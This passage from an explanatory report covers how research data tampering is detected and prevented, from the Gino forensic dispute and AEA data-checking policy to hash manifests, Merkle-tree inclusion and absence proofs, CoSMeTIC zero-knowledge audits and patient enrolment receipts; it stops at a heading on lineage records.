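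Emails and saved files can narrow down who had the data when it changed, which neither the row order nor a comparison of two files can do. But they may not identify who changed it, and their reliability depends on how accurate their dates are.

The dates are now in dispute too. In October 2023 Gino wrote on her website that she had found the correct dataset and that it agreed with the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated this file. Harvard has two copies of her work laptop's hard drive, and the 2021 copy has a different file with the same name in the same folder.

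Ackert's argument relies on two dates stored with the file that Gino says she found. Excel recorded the last save as 23 September 2023, and the laptop's operating system recorded the last modification as 17 July 2010. Saving an Excel file updates both dates, while copying it updates only the operating system's date. The operating system's date should therefore never be older than Excel's, but here it was 13 years older. Ackert concluded that somebody had set it back by hand. He also reports that the laptop's log shows the file arriving from a USB drive on the day of the 2023 save.

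In an affidavit that Simonsohn quotes, Gino denies that she or anyone acting for her created a backdated file or destroyed data. She says the file is genuine and that she found it around the summer of 2023, among materials from her former Harvard office.

### The legal position in late 2026

Gino denies all allegations of research misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She had sued in 2023, seeking $25 million from Harvard, her former dean and the three bloggers. Judge Myong Joun had earlier dismissed her defamation claims because she is a public figure and had not shown malice, according to Flaherty (2026), in *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case*. The claims against the bloggers have also been dismissed.

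On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims without a trial. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, quotes his finding that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". Joun stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. The ruling concerns whether Harvard treated her lawfully, so it does not establish who changed any of the data.

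Later that month Gino asked Joun to reconsider his ruling on her breach-of-contract claim. She argues that he applied the wrong standard and undermined Harvard's requirement of "clear and convincing evidence" for findings of misconduct. She also says that Harvard's finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). She argues that the other three papers were too old to investigate under Harvard's six-year limit. Harvard had treated them as eligible because she had cited them more recently.

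At the end of November, the court had not entered a final judgment. Harvard is still suing Gino for defamation, claiming that she gave it a falsified dataset to rebut the allegations. Harvard has also asked for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence, and the court is expected to hear evidence before deciding.

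## Economics journals: requiring raw data and checking where it came from

Harvard could compare Gino's posted data with earlier versions because it had access to her survey accounts and files. Journals don't have that access, but some economics journals now refuse to publish a paper until its authors hand over their raw data and explain where they got it.

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes the American Economic Review and several other journals. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, sets out what authors must supply before the AEA accepts a paper. The first requirement is a data availability statement, which explains how an independent researcher could obtain the original data and how much money and time that would likely take. Authors must write one even if they deposit every file.

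Authors must also deposit their raw data, whether they collected it themselves or got it from a source that readers can't use. They may leave a file out if it is confidential, or if a trusted repository already holds the exact extract under a permanent identifier. They should add the analysis dataset, unless a reader could rebuild it from accessible data in a reasonable time.

Finally, authors must supply every program that turns the raw data into the analysis dataset, even when nobody else may see the raw data. Readers of such a package can see, for example, that the code drops everyone under 18, but they can't count the people removed. A row ledger would show that number, but the policy does not require one.

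The policy also covers short papers from the Association's annual meeting, such as Reinhart and Rogoff's, although these get only a cursory review. If it had applied in 2010, readers should have had the working spreadsheet three years earlier.

### What counts as raw

The Association's data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, uses "raw" to mean files exactly as the researcher downloaded them, with the same names and in the same format. They are usually CSV or plain text, because few providers issue Stata files. The researcher cleans the data afterwards, in code that readers can inspect.

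Suppose a statistics office issues a CSV file in which −9 means a person refused to state their income and −8 means the person wasn't asked. An author converts the file to Stata's format, replaces both codes with blanks, and deposits the result as raw data. Readers can no longer tell the two groups apart. They also can't use a hash to compare the file with a fresh download, because the conversion changed the hash.

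Renaming a file does less damage, since its contents and hash stay the same, but it can make missing files harder to notice. Raw data can arrive as hundreds of files, which the code then combines. If the files keep the provider's names, a reader can compare them with the provider's list and see that March 2014 is missing. This is much harder if the author has renamed them data1 to data119.

A downloaded file can be missing data even if the author never altered it. IPUMS, a service that distributes census and survey data, lets researchers request an extract. When the AEA Data Editor's *What data to provide* was written, they had to do this by hand, and no code could repeat the request. An author who forgot to select one year would get a raw but incomplete file. Vilhuber therefore prefers authors to deposit the extract, the code that reads it and the data dictionary that IPUMS supplies with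 it. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey of American households, lets users share a saved query, so a reader can see what data the author requested.

If a provider preserves its data well and anyone can download them, Vilhuber rejects a deposited copy and tells the authors to cite the original. This is also better for authenticity, because readers get the file directly from the provider, not through the authors. He doesn't need the analysis dataset either if his team can rebuild it within two or three weeks on about 50 processor cores.

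### What a checker does with a package

Vilhuber's lab at Cornell handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks, after about 20 hours of training. The AEA Data Editor counts 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, or 1.6 rounds of checking for each. The manual page for the first part of the work, the Labor Dynamics Institute's *Data*, tells checkers what to do with the files before they run any code. The whole check goes roughly like this:

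1. Read the README and count the datasets that the article uses, including any that are not in the package.

2. Sort the data by how the checker will get them: from the deposit, from a website that the README names, or as a private copy from the authors.

3. Download whatever is on other websites, but only if this requires no registration or application. For data behind a login, the checker does not test the authors' directions.

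4. Scan the files for personal information such as names and addresses, and read the results of the scan, since the software can be wrong. Check that the files open and that the variables have labels.

5. Record the restrictions on each dataset, whether anyone besides the authors can get it, and why it is missing from the package if it is. The form offers reasons such as size, cost, confidentiality and licensing.

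6. Run the code and compare the output with the article.

7. Send the authors a report. They correct the package and, if necessary, the checker starts again.

The form in step 5 also has a "data provenance" field for where the checker is getting the data, usually given as the web address of the deposit. The field therefore records only the last link in the lineage. The earlier links are in the README, in the authors' own words.

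Step 6 is narrower than it may sound. Brodeur and colleagues report that data editors' teams at the leading journals they studied make sure that the output is similar to the published results, but do not look for coding errors. The manual's page on data also includes no instruction for checkers to compare the number of records with a count from the source.

### The policy and the four claims

How much the policy can establish about authenticity, completeness, exclusion rules and fixity depends mainly on who else holds the raw data.

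| Claim | Anyone can download the raw data | Only the authors have the source records |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Compare the file with a new download | Rests on the authors' word |
| Completeness | Compare the records with the provider's | No outside count, unless a registration or another party supplies one |
| Exclusion rules | Read and rerun the cleaning code | The same, but only from the deposited file onwards |
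| Fixity | From the date of deposit | From the date of deposit |

The policy is most useful for checking exclusion rules. Take the analyst who deleted the records of 25 patients who had not recovered. If the cleaning code deletes them, any reader can find that line and see how the result changes without it. Undocumented cleaning also tends to come to light, because the code can't turn the raw file into the analysis dataset without it.

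The analyst can avoid this by deleting the 25 rows by hand and depositing the remaining 175 as raw data, and the checker would have no reason to object. But the policy at least forces the analyst to make a false statement about a particular file, which an investigator with access to the hospital's records could later disprove.

For experiments, the policy provides something closer to a control total. Authors must register randomised trials and supply the original instructions and details of how they selected participants. If the registration gave a planned sample of 200 and the raw file has 175 people, a reader can ask about the other 25. They may never have been recruited, since researchers often recruit fewer people than they planned.

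Fixity is simpler. Once the data editor accepts a deposit, it becomes the version of record, and a separate policy governs any changes. Some repositories also display a hash for each file. But authors deposit their data after they know the results, so these measures don't cover the period when they had the most reason to change the data.

### Rebuilding datasets from their sources

A harder test than rerunning a package is to go back to the original source and build the analysis dataset again. The SCORE project did this for some of its papers. Its results are in Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, which Nature published in 2026. (The figures below come from the accepted manuscript, and differ by a point or two from those in the Center for Open Science's announcement.)

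The team took a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They searched for the data online and, when that failed, wrote to the authors. They obtained the authors' data for 146 papers, or 24.3%. The share was 54% in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education. For another 37 papers, they found the source data and could reconstruct the dataset.

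Analysts then tested 145 papers. They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if each was within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for a p-value. Counts of papers can be fractional because each claim in a paper with four claims counts as a quarter of a paper.

| What the analysts had | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
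|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Data rebuilt from sources | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

When analysts did not have the original code and had to write their own from the paper's description, the share of results they reproduced at least approximately was 15 percentage points lower (middle row). When they also had to prepare the data themselves, it was another 35 points lower. Preparing the data therefore seems harder to recover from a published paper than the analysis. The groups are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows come close but do not overlap (55% to 89%, and 24% to 52%).

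The comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and a paper that uses census files may need more preparation than one that uses a small survey. The authors sometimes supplied raw data, which also needs preparing. A provider may have revised its data since publication, and then an analyst who did everything right would still get a different answer. Miske and colleagues stress that a failure to reproduce a result does not mean that the finding is wrong. It also doesn't show that the authors dropped records.

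A successful rebuild is much better evidence than a successful rerun. If someone starts from the provider's files, follows the stated rules and gets the same number of records and the same estimates, the authors are unlikely to have removed any records beyond those the rules exclude. Sample size was one of the statistics analysts could compare. Only 4.4 of the 39.7 papers passed this test exactly.

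Journal policies seem to help. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals with no policy on sharing or checking, and for 88% in journals that required authors to share data. Precise reproduction was also more common in journals that required data (71%) than in those with no policy (40%), although Miske and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The rate was no higher in journals that ran their own checks (65%), but this is weak evidence because only 3% of the 62 journals had such checks in 2018. By mid-2025, 19% did.

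### Errors in building the data

The Institute for Replication's study, which found that over 85% of results were reproducible, used more recent papers from journals with stricter rules. All 110 papers appeared in 2022 or 2023 in 12 journals that require authors to share data and code, and most of these journals have a data editor. If requiring packages were enough to expose the data's whole lineage, the packages for these papers should have exposed it.

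Virtually every package contained the cleaned data and the analysis code, but only about 30% also contained the raw data and the cleaning code. Brodeur and colleagues counted a paper as reproducible if its results could be obtained from the raw data or, if the package had none, from the cleaned data. Many of the successful reproductions therefore started from data that someone had already filtered and merged.

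The teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies. Some studies had several kinds:

| Where the error was | Studies |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 10 |
| Sample or observations | 8 |
| Main independent variable | 5 |
| Dependent variable | 4 |
| Estimation | 2 |
| Statistical inference | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

The first four rows concern how the authors built their variables or sample. They account for 27 of the 36 entries, compared with four for estimation and inference. Not every error changed a study's conclusions, but the serious ones included a treatment variable with the wrong value for many or all observations, and a dataset with a very large number of duplicates.

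Duplicate records can do as much harm as missing ones, and they often come from a merge. If a file of clinics lists one clinic twice, joining it to a file of patients produces two copies of each of that clinic's patients. If every record in a dataset appears twice, the usual formula uses twice the true sample size, which divides the standard error by √2. An insignificant t-statistic of 1.5 then becomes a significant 2.1. A row ledger would show more records after the merge than before it.

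Most of these papers had already passed a data editor's check, which was not designed to find such errors. The original authors did not dispute that the errors existed, though some disagreed about their importance. Brodeur and colleagues think the true number is higher, partly because teams can't find mistakes in cleaning code they don't have.

They also found no sign that results held up better when authors had supplied raw data or cleaning code. That is a reason not to treat raw data as a mark of quality. But they tested whether results survived other reasonable choices of method, which doesn't show whether records were missing.

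### When the data are confidential

Tax records, medical files and company data often can't go into a public package. In those cases, the American Economic Association requires authors to publish their code, name the data source with contact details, keep the data for at least five years after publication, and help people who try to replicate the work. It generally does not accept an offer to share data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets them.

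Ideally, other researchers apply to the data provider, as the authors did. They then receive a copy that the authors haven't handled and can compare it with the authors' copy. Few readers will do this, because it may take months and be expensive.

Alternatively, a third party can run the code, such as someone who already has permission to work in a statistical agency's secure data centre. The American Economic Association's *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance* lists a protocol for this. Running the code on the authors' copy of the data only checks whether it reproduces the results, while running the cleaning code on a new extract from the agency also tests whether the authors' copy was complete.

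Authors can also give the data editor a private copy of confidential data. The lab receives it through a secure link, separate from the public deposit, and signs a non-disclosure agreement if necessary. It runs the code but never publishes the data. This lets many such papers go through the same check as any other, but the file still comes from the authors.

Miske and colleagues mention synthetic data as another option. These are invented records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones, and outsiders can use them to test the code. They can't show whether the real data are complete, because they are modeled on the file the authors have. If 25 patients are missing from that file, the synthetic version will have the same misleading recovery rate.

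In the hardest cases, the data provider, usually a company, wants to stay anonymous. The AEA Data Editor's *What to do when you have private, even anonymous data* (2026) reports five such cases in twelve months and acknowledges that a fraudster's first move would be to claim that the source is secret. Authors must tell the data editor, Vilhuber, who the provider is. He then usually contacts the provider, typically by video or phone, and independently confirms the identity of the person he speaks to. He asks whether the authors got access, how they got it, whether others could, and why the name must stay secret. He gives his opinion to the journal's editor, who decides whether to proceed. A footnote in the published article states that the data editor learned the provider's identity and verified the agreement and the access.

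This is a check on authenticity because it does not rely on the authors alone. An author who invented a company would find it hard to pass. But the footnote is evidence only of access, not of what the file contains. A company can truthfully confirm that it supplied data to an author who later deleted half of them. The AEA Data Editor admits that there are probably ways to game the process, but says it includes undisclosed checks, which may cover the data's content and its consistency with public figures.

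Editors could also ask the provider how many records it sent, which would take almost no effort. The Hartford's count exposed the surplus rows in the honesty-pledge paper eleven years after publication, but an editor who had phoned the company in 2012 might have had that count the same week.

### A source that MIT could not vouch for

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", on how AI affects the discovery of new materials. The Decoder identifies him as Aidan Toner-Rodgers. He had also submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, which the AEA does not publish.

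Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT professors thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May it published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which said that MIT had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research based on them. MIT asked for the preprint to be withdrawn and said that the author, who was no longer at MIT, had been told to request this but had not yet done so.

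MIT did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law and its own policy, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether the records were invented, altered or merely impossible to trace. They also can't use the statement to check MIT's conclusion. They have to trust its review, much as readers of an article with an anonymous source have to trust the data editor's phone call.

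Rerunning the student's code would not have answered the question. Vilhuber's procedure might have done better, because the student would have had to name the source and Vilhuber would normally have tried to reach it. But the AEA runs its checks shortly before a journal accepts a paper, and this paper attracted attention long before that stage. According to Acemoglu and Autor, it was already being discussed extensively in the literature on AI and science, although no refereed journal had published it.

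## Hashing raw records and proving that none was left out

Economics journals record a fixed version of a dataset on the day its authors deposit it, when the authors already know their results. Hashing the data months earlier takes almost no effort and can make any later change detectable. How much the hash proves depends on which records it covers, who computed it and when.

### A plain manifest

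A manifest is a list of files with a hash for each one. A useful manifest also gives each file's size, the time, and the name of whoever computed the hash. For the trial with 200 patients it might look like this (the values are invented):

| File | Size | SHA-256 | Time | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outcomes.csv | 41,208 bytes | 9f2c…e81a | 2 March, 09:14 | Hospital data office |
| randomisation.csv | 6,630 bytes | 04bd…7c35 | 2 March, 09:15 | Hospital pharmacy |

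A manifest line with no matching file means a file is missing, and a file smaller than its listed size suggests it was cut short. As with a single hash, the hospital should keep the manifest where the analyst can't edit it.

*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes MedSci Skills, an open-source toolkit for writing clinical papers with language models and checking those papers. Its manifests hold a SHA-256 hash of every input file and every table derived from it, plus a separate hash of the values in each column. One command recomputes all the hashes and reports any difference.

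The column hashes help diagnose a change. If somebody edits a patient's outcome, only the outcome column's hash changes. If somebody deletes a patient's record, every column loses a value, so normally every column's hash changes. A hash of the whole file would change in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

Nam and colleagues used the toolkit to produce three demonstration papers from public data, including one on 5,010 adults in a US health survey. When the team checked a fresh copy, all three manifests matched. They then compared the 136 numerical claims in the papers with the hashed tables. Of these, 74 matched a value exactly, 48 were rounded or derived from one, and 14 had no match.

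These checks link a printed number to a stored table, and the table to a stored input file. They don't show that the input file was complete when the toolkit hashed it. A reader can check this for the survey by downloading the data from the agency that published them, but can't do the same for a hospital's private file. Nam and colleagues say that a clean check means only that one specific mechanical failure did not occur. Their automatic checks found all 27 errors they planted, but those errors concerned things like citations, code, arithmetic and style, not rows deleted from the input before hashing. Nam founded Aperivue, which releases the toolkit, and the paper declares this interest.

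A manifest doesn't record which file came from which either, and that requires a lineage graph.

### The same table with two hashes

If an analyst saves the same table as a CSV file and as a Stata file, the two files have different hashes. A hash is computed from a file's bytes, and CSV stores 12.5 as four characters while Stata stores it as a binary number. Two CSV files of the same table can also have different hashes if one program writes 12.5 and another writes 12.50.

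A program can make such copies match by hashing their content in a standard form. Dataverse, software that many universities use to run data repositories, does this with a Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF). It rounds each number to a fixed number of significant digits, cuts text to a fixed length, writes the data in a standard format, and hashes the result. According to Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*, copies of the same data in Stata and in SPSS, another statistics program, therefore get the same fingerprint.

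The fingerprint includes the settings used to compute it. The example in the documentation for *unf*, an R package, begins "UNF:3:4,128", which means version 3, four significant digits and 128 characters of text. At four digits, 10,001 and 10,004 both become 10,000, so swapping those two patient numbers, or changing an odometer reading from 10,001 to 10,004 miles, would leave the fingerprint the same. Using more digits reduces this problem but makes harmless differences in how programs store decimals more likely to change the fingerprint.

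Two programs must also follow exactly the same rules for the standard form. Dataverse's *UNF Version 6* is still marked as a draft and asks other developers to write their own implementations so that they can compare results.

Dataverse computes a UNF only for tables that it can read. Other files get only an MD5 value by default, although the repository can choose a stronger method, as Durbin explains in *How does UNF (and MD5) work in Dataverse?* (2019). MD5 is still good at detecting accidental damage, but researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 value, so a dishonest depositor could prepare two such files in advance and swap them later.

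Keeping both kinds of hash makes sense because the file hash shows that the original file is unchanged, and the fingerprint shows that a converted copy has the same content. The DDI Alliance's metadata standard, which many social-science archives use, has separate labels for the two so that nobody confuses them.

### Who computed the hash, and when

Take the analyst who deleted 25 patients from the hospital's file. A hash could enter the story at three points:

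| Who computes it, and when | What a later match shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst, after the deletion | The 175 rows have not changed since | Whether the analyst deleted anything first |
| The analyst, on receiving the data | The file is one that the analyst had at that time | Whether the analyst changed it before hashing, or hashed several versions |
| The hospital, which signs it on sending the data | The file is exactly what the hospital sent | Whether the hospital's own records are right and complete |

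The second row is better than the first, but it still depends on the analyst's honesty on the day the data arrived.

An independent time-stamp strengthens the second row. The analyst sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. The service never receives the data, and its signature shows that the file existed by that time. Francesca Gino says she found a dataset in 2023, and a time-stamp from July 2010 would have settled whether it existed then. Without one, Harvard's expert had to argue from dates stored on a laptop.

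A time-stamp doesn't show that the file was the only version stamped. An analyst could time-stamp ten versions with different patients missing, wait for the results and then reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, researchers can enter a single hash in the trial's public registration, where a second entry would be visible and need an explanation.

The time-stamp is also most useful if it comes before the analyst can tell which deletions would help. Suppose the analyst hashes the outcomes before learning who received the drug. Deleting 25 of the 80 patients who did not recover would then remove an average of 12.5 from each arm. Both recovery rates would rise to about 69%, and the drug would still appear to have no effect.

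In the third row, the hospital adds a digital signature, which it produces from the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An analyst who deletes a row can compute a new hash but can't produce the hospital's signature for it. The hospital should also sign a description of the scope, such as "all patients randomised from January to June, 200 records". Otherwise, if someone chose the wrong dates and the export was missing a month, the hospital could still sign it and the signature would be valid.

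A dishonest hospital could still send one signed version to the regulator and another to the analyst. Engineers face the same problem with the certificates that identify websites. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes a system in which each issuer keeps and signs a log of everything it issues. Other parties check that the log works correctly and add their own signatures. An ethics committee could check and sign a hospital's log in the same way.

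### One hash for many records

To check the hash of a whole file, a person needs the whole file, and a hospital can't give that to every patient or journalist. A Merkle tree lets someone check a single record without seeing the others. It hashes the records, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
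             /                \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, h34 is the hash of h3 followed by h4, and so on.

Suppose the hospital has published the root, and patient 3 wants to check that her record is in the tree. She has her own record, and the hospital gives her three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then does the following:

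1. She hashes her record to get h3.
2. She hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. She hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. She hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the published root.

If the hospital had recorded her as "recovered" when her copy says "not recovered", h3 would be different, and so would every hash above it. The proof would fail unless the hospital found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, which isn't practical.

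Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million takes 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes.

The proof gives patient 3 the hash of patient 4's record. If that record contains only a patient number and "recovered" or "not recovered", she could hash both possibilities and see which one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it, and giving the salt only to the patient whose record it is.

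Developers can commit to a model's training data in much the same way, as a system called ZKPROV does.

### Accounting for every record

Suppose the hospital publishes a signed root and the number 200 before anyone analyses the trial. A reader who later receives a paper based on 175 patients can ask for all 200 record hashes, which take up 6,400 bytes, and rebuild the tree. If the result matches the published root, the list is complete. (For a million records, the list would take 32 megabytes.)

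The reader can then look up what happened to each entry in the row ledger, which should mark 175 hashes as used and give a reason for leaving out each of the other 25. The analyst can no longer pretend that those 25 patients did not exist. They could still invent a reason for leaving them out, but readers could judge that reason and an investigator could compare it with the hospital's files.

Checking against a list of hashes is stricter than checking a control total, which would miss a transfer that loses 50 cases and loads another 50 twice. With the list, 50 hashes would have no match in the loaded data and another 50 would appear there twice.

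If the full list is too long to check, the reader can sample it by picking random numbers between 1 and 200. For each number, the analyst has to produce the record's hash, its path to the root and its line in the ledger. If 25 of the 200 records are unaccounted for, 23 draws give at least a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The reader should choose the numbers, because the analyst would avoid the gaps.

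### Proving that a record is absent

Sometimes people need proof that a record is not in the data. For example, a patient who withdrew consent may want proof that the study left out her record. An ordinary Merkle tree can't show this unless someone checks every leaf.

In *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves*, alinush (2023) warns that sorting the records is a secure way to prove one is absent only if whoever built the tree sorted it correctly. In a correctly sorted tree, if patients 103 and 105 are next to each other, patient 104 can't be in the tree. But a dishonest builder could put patient 104 at the far end, then show 103 and 105 side by side as "proof" that she is absent. Sorting is therefore a poor choice when the builder is the person under suspicion.

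A sparse Merkle tree avoids the problem by giving every possible record a fixed position. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) defines it as a tree with a separate leaf for every possible output of a hash function. With SHA-256 that is 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far too many to store, but nearly all are empty, and a computer can compute the hash of an empty branch once and reuse it.

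Suppose a hash function has only eight outputs, from 000 to 111, and patient 104's identifier hashes to 101. Her record can only be at the leaf reached from the root by going right, left and right. If the checker finds the agreed value for "empty" at that leaf and the hashes lead to the published root, her record isn't in the tree. The digital-identity project iden3 points out that the proof of absence is therefore an ordinary proof of inclusion for an empty value.

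Dahlberg and colleagues could generate such proofs in under 4 milliseconds. According to *Optimizing sparse Merkle trees*, a simple implementation needs 256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, compared with 640 bytes in an ordinary tree. Most of those hashes belong to empty branches, though, and the checker already has them. In a tree of a million records, only about 20 hashes would have to be sent.

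### CoSMeTIC: was this patient in this test?

The proofs so far concern a list of records, but they don't show that the published statistic was computed from that list. A reader can check this by rerunning the analysis if the data are public, but not if the records are confidential.

*CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for clinical studies that connects the two. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show, without revealing the inputs, that someone carried out a stated calculation correctly. Participants can use them to check whether a particular statistical test used their data.

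CoSMeTIC builds a sparse Merkle tree that calculates as it goes up. Each occupied leaf holds a number or a short list of numbers derived from one participant's record. Each parent combines the values of its two children, usually by adding them, so the root holds the total for the whole study. The system supports three tests:

| Test | Question | What each person contributes | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
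| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Do two groups have different distributions? | A 1 in the range containing their value, 0 elsewhere | Find the largest gap between the groups' cumulative shares |
| Likelihood ratio | Does a fuller model fit better than a reduced one? | The log-likelihood of their outcome under each model | Double the difference between the two totals |
| Accuracy | How often does a model classify people correctly? | 1 if it was right about them, 0 if not | Divide by the number of people |

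The first test compares two groups on the length of a repeated stretch of DNA. The organisation running the study gives a participant a proof that the value in her leaf came from her own record and, for each level of the tree, a proof that the parent's value is the sum of its children's. If all of these proofs are valid and lead to the published root, she was included. For someone who was left out, the steps are the same, but the path starts from an empty leaf.

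The method works when the order of the records doesn't matter, as with sums, products, minimums and maximums. It can't yet handle medians or rank-based tests, which rules out some common clinical analyses.

The calculation is also open to inspection. Shahid and colleagues suggest that regulators approve standard versions in advance, and anyone can check that the organisation used the approved one. If an analysis ignored heart attacks after 10 February, as Merck's did, that date would have to be in the approved calculation, where the regulator could question it.

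### A weakness in single proofs

In an ordinary Merkle tree, the root fixes every record beneath it. CoSMeTIC's root is the hash of a total, which many different sets of records can share. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the proofs about the leaves bind the individual participants instead.

Even so, a single person's proof seems weaker than the paper claims. Suppose the total is 20 and a patient contributed 1, so everyone else contributed 19. The organisation could falsely prove that the study left her out by starting from an empty leaf worth 0 and claiming that the others contributed 20. The sum would be correct and the root would still match. This would fail in an ordinary tree, where each parent is a hash of both children, so a false sibling would change the root.

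The paper's fuller check should catch the false figure by comparing all the participants' proofs to find subtotals that no participant's path accounts for. This requires the organisation to release all of those proofs, and a patient who checks only her own doesn't get that protection.

Another reason for the fuller check is that an exclusion proof shows only that one version of a participant's record is absent. A leaf's position depends on the record and secret salts, not on the participant's name, so the tree could contain another version with a different value or salt. The fuller check also compares every occupied leaf with the health database that supplied the records, which should expose any such version.

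### What the experiments show

Shahid and colleagues tested CoSMeTIC on a virtual machine with 16 processors and 100 GB of memory. The first test compared 12 healthy people with 12 who had Huntington's disease, using values simulated from published summary statistics. The other two tests used 12 of 564 records on how well HIV samples resist the drug temsavir.

| Test | Preparation time | Result |
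|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 48–49 minutes | 0.999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 40–44 minutes | 386.78 |
| Accuracy | 48–50 minutes | 0.749 |

The preparation time covers converting the calculation into a form the proof software can handle and filling in the private values. The keys for making proofs take up 10 to 13 GB each, while those for checking them take up about 3 MB, so most of the burden falls on the organisation running the study.

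Each result was the same at all four levels of numerical precision tested. With 12 people in each group, the largest gap must be a multiple of 1/12, so 0.999 and 0.749 are presumably 1 and 9/12 with small rounding errors that don't matter here.

The likelihood-ratio result of 386.78 is odder. For 12 people, it means that the fuller model made a typical person's outcome about ten million times as likely as the reduced model did. This looks more like a numerical artefact than a fact about HIV. The proof shows only that the software did the stated calculation, so a strange result is no reason to doubt it.

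Shahid and colleagues report no test with more than 12 people in a group, though they call the system scalable, and the VIGOR trial had 8,076 patients. Each participant also needs one proof for their leaf and one for every level of the tree, which would be 257 proofs with a 256-bit hash.

### Whom the reader still has to trust

CoSMeTIC assumes that the organisation running the study may be dishonest. The organisation may choose participants after seeing their outcomes, leave out inconvenient ones, or try to pass off one person's data as another's. The system limits what such an organisation can do but relies on other parties.

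CoSMeTIC depends most on the health database, which has to hold each participant's true record and salts and supply proofs that a record belongs to it. If the database attaches one patient's results to another's identity, CoSMeTIC can't detect the mismatch. Somebody also has to generate the secret numbers behind the proof system honestly, in a public ceremony. If that party worked with the organisation, the two could forge proofs. The organisation could also ignore a patient who asks for her proof, because the mathematics doesn't prevent that.

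Shahid and colleagues say that CoSMeTIC can't certify that a study included all eligible participants. They suggest letting a regulator who suspects an omission name some patients and require the organisation to recalculate the result with them included. In the trial with 25 missing patients, the drug's recovery rate would fall from 80% to 60%.

This would be powerful evidence, but the regulator needs a list from the health database or another source to know whom to name. A large change in the result also doesn't prove misconduct. If the protocol excluded 25 people because they never took the drug, adding them back could change the result just as much, so the regulator would still need the dated exclusion rule.

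### Patients who never entered the tree

Every method in this section protects records only once they have been committed. If a nurse never enters patient 104 in the hospital's system, the hospital will sign a root for 199 patients instead of 200. The count will match and every proof will be valid, so the study will look complete. The omission can be detected only from a record held by somebody else.

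Participants can make the commitments themselves. In *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon and Fan, 2025), each person posts a salted hash of their own data on a public board that nobody can edit before sending the data to the analyst. The analyst publishes a median, with random noise to protect privacy, and a proof of the calculation. A checker compares the hashes in the proof with every hash on the board, so an analyst who dropped 25 people would fail the check. For up to 7,000 entries, making the proof takes minutes and checking it takes less than a second. Kwon and Fan assume that all the participants are honest and don't work together, and the method can't count anyone who never posts.

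Hospitals could more easily give each patient a signed receipt when she joins a trial. If the study later couldn't show her record in the tree, the receipt would prove that she had been enrolled. The public logs for website certificates already work this way. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a signed time-stamp from a log can later demand proof that the log contains the certificate. If the log can't provide it, that is evidence that the log has not worked correctly.

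Not every patient has to check their receipt. If each patient has a 10% chance of checking and 25 patients are left out, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If only one patient is left out, the chance is 10%. For small omissions, it is better to give copies of all the receipts to a trial registry, which can compare them with the tree automatically.

An enrolment receipt shows that a patient joined the trial, but not what happened to her afterwards. To protect the outcome as well, the hospital would have to issue a second receipt when it records the result. In a trial that measures deaths, the records of patients who died matter most, but those patients can't check their receipts, so a relative or the registry would have to do it for them.

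## Lineage records: tracing an analysis file back to its sources

Tracing a results table back to its sources requires a lineage record of the files and steps that produced it, because a hash manifest does not record which files were derived from which.

Some AI research software now writes such records automatically. AIPOCH, a company in Singapore, makes an open-source program called Open-Science, in which researchers give tasks to an AI agent that writes and runs code. The program can export a whole session as a single .science file. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes and tests the format, but the evidence comes from the product's own developers.

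### A table linked to its task, run and review

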